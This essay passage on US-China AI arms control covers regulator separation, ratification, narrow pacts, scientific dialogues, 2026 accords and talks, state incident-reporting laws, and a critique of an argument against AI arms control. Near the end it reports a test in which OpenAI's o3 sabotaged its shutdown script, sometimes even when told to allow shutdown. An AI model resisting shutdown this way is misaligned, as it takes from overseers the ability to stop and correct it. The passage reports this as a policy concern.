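But a government that wants a technology badly enough can remove the liability. In 1957 Congress limited what nuclear companies would owe after a reactor accident, because the companies were unwilling to build reactors otherwise. If Washington races mainly out of fear of China, it would probably do the same for AI companies. American court cases also wouldn't reassure Beijing much, since they wouldn't reduce what the American military could do with AI.

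### Separating the promoter from the regulator

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics, including some of the commission's own experts, accused it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and weapons work to a separate agency.

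The split helped less than its supporters had hoped. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. The split also did little to slow the nuclear arms race, because the weapons laboratories kept their mission and funding.

The US Commerce Department now has a similar mix of duties. It promotes exports of American AI, licenses chip sales to China and houses the centre that tests advanced models. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license such models. Their 2025 bill would have put a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which builds supercomputers for AI, so it too has reasons to promote the technology.

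The nuclear precedent suggests that an independent regulator would make American AI somewhat safer. But it would not end a race that began out of fear, because a president who thinks a pause would be disastrous can overrule the regulator or appoint a more compliant one.

### Getting a deal approved

No president has sent the Senate an AI treaty, but the difficulty of ratification may discourage presidents from negotiating one. The usual remedies are an executive agreement, a side payment or a negotiator whom hawks trust. By the logic of the ratification premium, Trump could win support for an AI agreement with Beijing with fewer concessions at home than a Democrat could.

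A president's personal agreement may not outlast his time in office. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Many Chinese experts expect hostility to return after Trump leaves, if not sooner. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's summary of an essay in that magazine, describes how Beijing is trying to secure practical gains that later American leaders might want to keep. For AI, this favours a warning system with permanent technical staff over a statement by two presidents.

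Side payments can also defeat the purpose of an agreement. Senators might accept limits on training in return for more military AI, but Chinese planners would take the military AI into account too. And if the governments themselves don't want a deal, making one easier to ratify won't help.

### Pacts between enemies

Governments with incompatible aims for the world can still agree on measures that each would want whatever the other did. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, although each still hoped its own system would prevail. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. They didn't have to trust each other, because each already wanted to prevent his own software from starting a nuclear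 war.

Such pacts are easy to keep because they require so little. Limits on battlefield AI would be harder to keep. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council explains that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. A side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so a rule requiring approval would depend on each side trusting or inspecting the other.

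If ideology is not the cause, a policy of small pacts wastes the chance of a much larger agreement, which two frightened governments might have been able to verify.

### Scientists and slogans

If the rivalry persists because each country has come to see itself as the other's opponent, contact between people outside government might change that. Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed several red lines in Beijing in 2024, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The precedent is the Pugwash meetings, whose Soviet participants later advised Gorbachev. They gained that influence only when a leader who wanted their advice came to power, about three decades after the meetings began.

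Such contacts are also easy to attack. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, but by September he was leading AI talks with China.

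Alexandr Wang has changed his emphasis too. In January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence.

The way people talk about AI can therefore change quite quickly. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what they do next, as it did with Gorbachev's speeches.

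### Matching the remedy to the cause

The entries below are inferences from the cases in earlier sections and from the stag hunt.

| Remedy | Fear of the rival | Gains for companies or agencies | Deals blocked at home | Incompatible aims | Rivalry as identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified limits and warnings | Helps if inspectors can find hidden sites | Fails while the private gain is large | Wins over opponents who fear cheating | Helps only where both want the limit | May help as contact becomes routine |
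| Disclosure, liability, independent advice | Does little to reassure the rival | Helps | Helps little | Fails | May discredit exaggerated claims |
| Separate regulator | Does little to reassure the rival | Helps against agencies, less against companies | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Executive agreements and side payments | Helps only if the deal includes checks | May reward the programmes it should limit | Helps until a later president withdraws | Fails | Fails |
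| Narrow pacts | Prevents some accidents but leaves the race | Succeeds only where nobody loses much | Needs little approval | Helps | May start a habit of cooperation |
| Scientific contacts, calmer language | Helps only alongside costly signals | Fails | Helps little | Fails | Helps |

If several causes would each be enough to sustain the race, no single remedy in the table will end it.

### What the current instruments can do

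On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force.

In the table's terms, the accord is a weak remedy for the companies' incentives. An auditor may find that a company has cut corners, but the accord sets no legal penalty for doing so. Auditing also doesn't slow anyone down, so it leaves the race between American companies much as it was. China is not a party to the accord, so Beijing has little reason to feel safer.

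The US-China dialogue addresses fear, or at least fear of accidents. Its first session took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). After that month's summit, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and promised to meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They published different texts, one about "SI" and the other about "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, so the two sides avoided a quarrel over the name (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

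The advantages of putting trade officials in charge of the talks are that they can trade one concession for another and have less stake in military AI than generals do. But they may also treat safety as something to exchange for chips or soybeans. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, by 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

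The most concrete result reported that month came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers more than the Biden agreement on nuclear weapons but is less firm. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the meeting. Volný reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not military limits. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

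The two sides had scheduled another session of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that they go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared testing methods are a good subject for a narrow pact because they could make both countries' models safer even if neither government trusts the other.

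Meanwhile, competition over chips has intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain" in early December. The dialogue may therefore reduce the danger of an accident while each side still fears falling behind. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

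American state laws, though they mainly regulate companies, could supply the kind of information that the dialogue lacks and that Triolo thinks a warning channel needs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires incident reports. Chinese officials can read the published safety plans, though they may not believe them.

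Trump and parts of the industry want to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The head of the American Edge Project argues that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

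Fear of China is a poor reason to abolish a duty to report accidents, since reporting delays a company very little. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is more reasonable. A single federal reporting law would be simpler for companies and would make the information available to American diplomats. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would leave the federal government knowing less about the incidents it has promised to discuss with China.

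### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject verified limits altogether. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, which also published the attack on the action-reaction theory, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think the rivalry comes from incompatible aims for the world order. Their argument has four main steps:

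1. American courts would enforce an agreement at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it.
2. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else.
3. Inspectors can't verify limits on AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon.
4. The United States and its allies control the best chips and the tools for making them, so Washington should deny these to China and advance as fast as possible.

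The secret Soviet germ weapons programme supports their first step. But the treaty it violated had no inspectors, so it is stronger evidence against unverified promises, such as the one Bessent described in November, than against verified limits.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors can't tell how someone will use a model, but to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors would only need to find and check the chips. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that this is possible either, but their own policy of denial also depends on tracking chips, including those already abroad and those that Chinese companies rent online. They acknowledge that smuggling and rented computing power undermine the present controls. If too many chips go undetected, denial will fail for the same reason as verification. Denial does have one practical advantage, since it doesn't need China to admit inspectors.

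The article gives too little weight to accidents. It describes a 2025 Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. (The article discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part.) It concludes that AI models may need to be treated as agents in their own right, yet recommends moving as quickly as possible. If racing makes a loss of control more likely, a limit that helps China catch up could still leave Americans safer.

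Denial could also make China more dangerous if fear is part of the cause. Gulf News reports that Alibaba is already training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and tools has a half-life of five to ten years. That gives Washington a reason to bargain with it while it lasts, for example by offering to license more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them.
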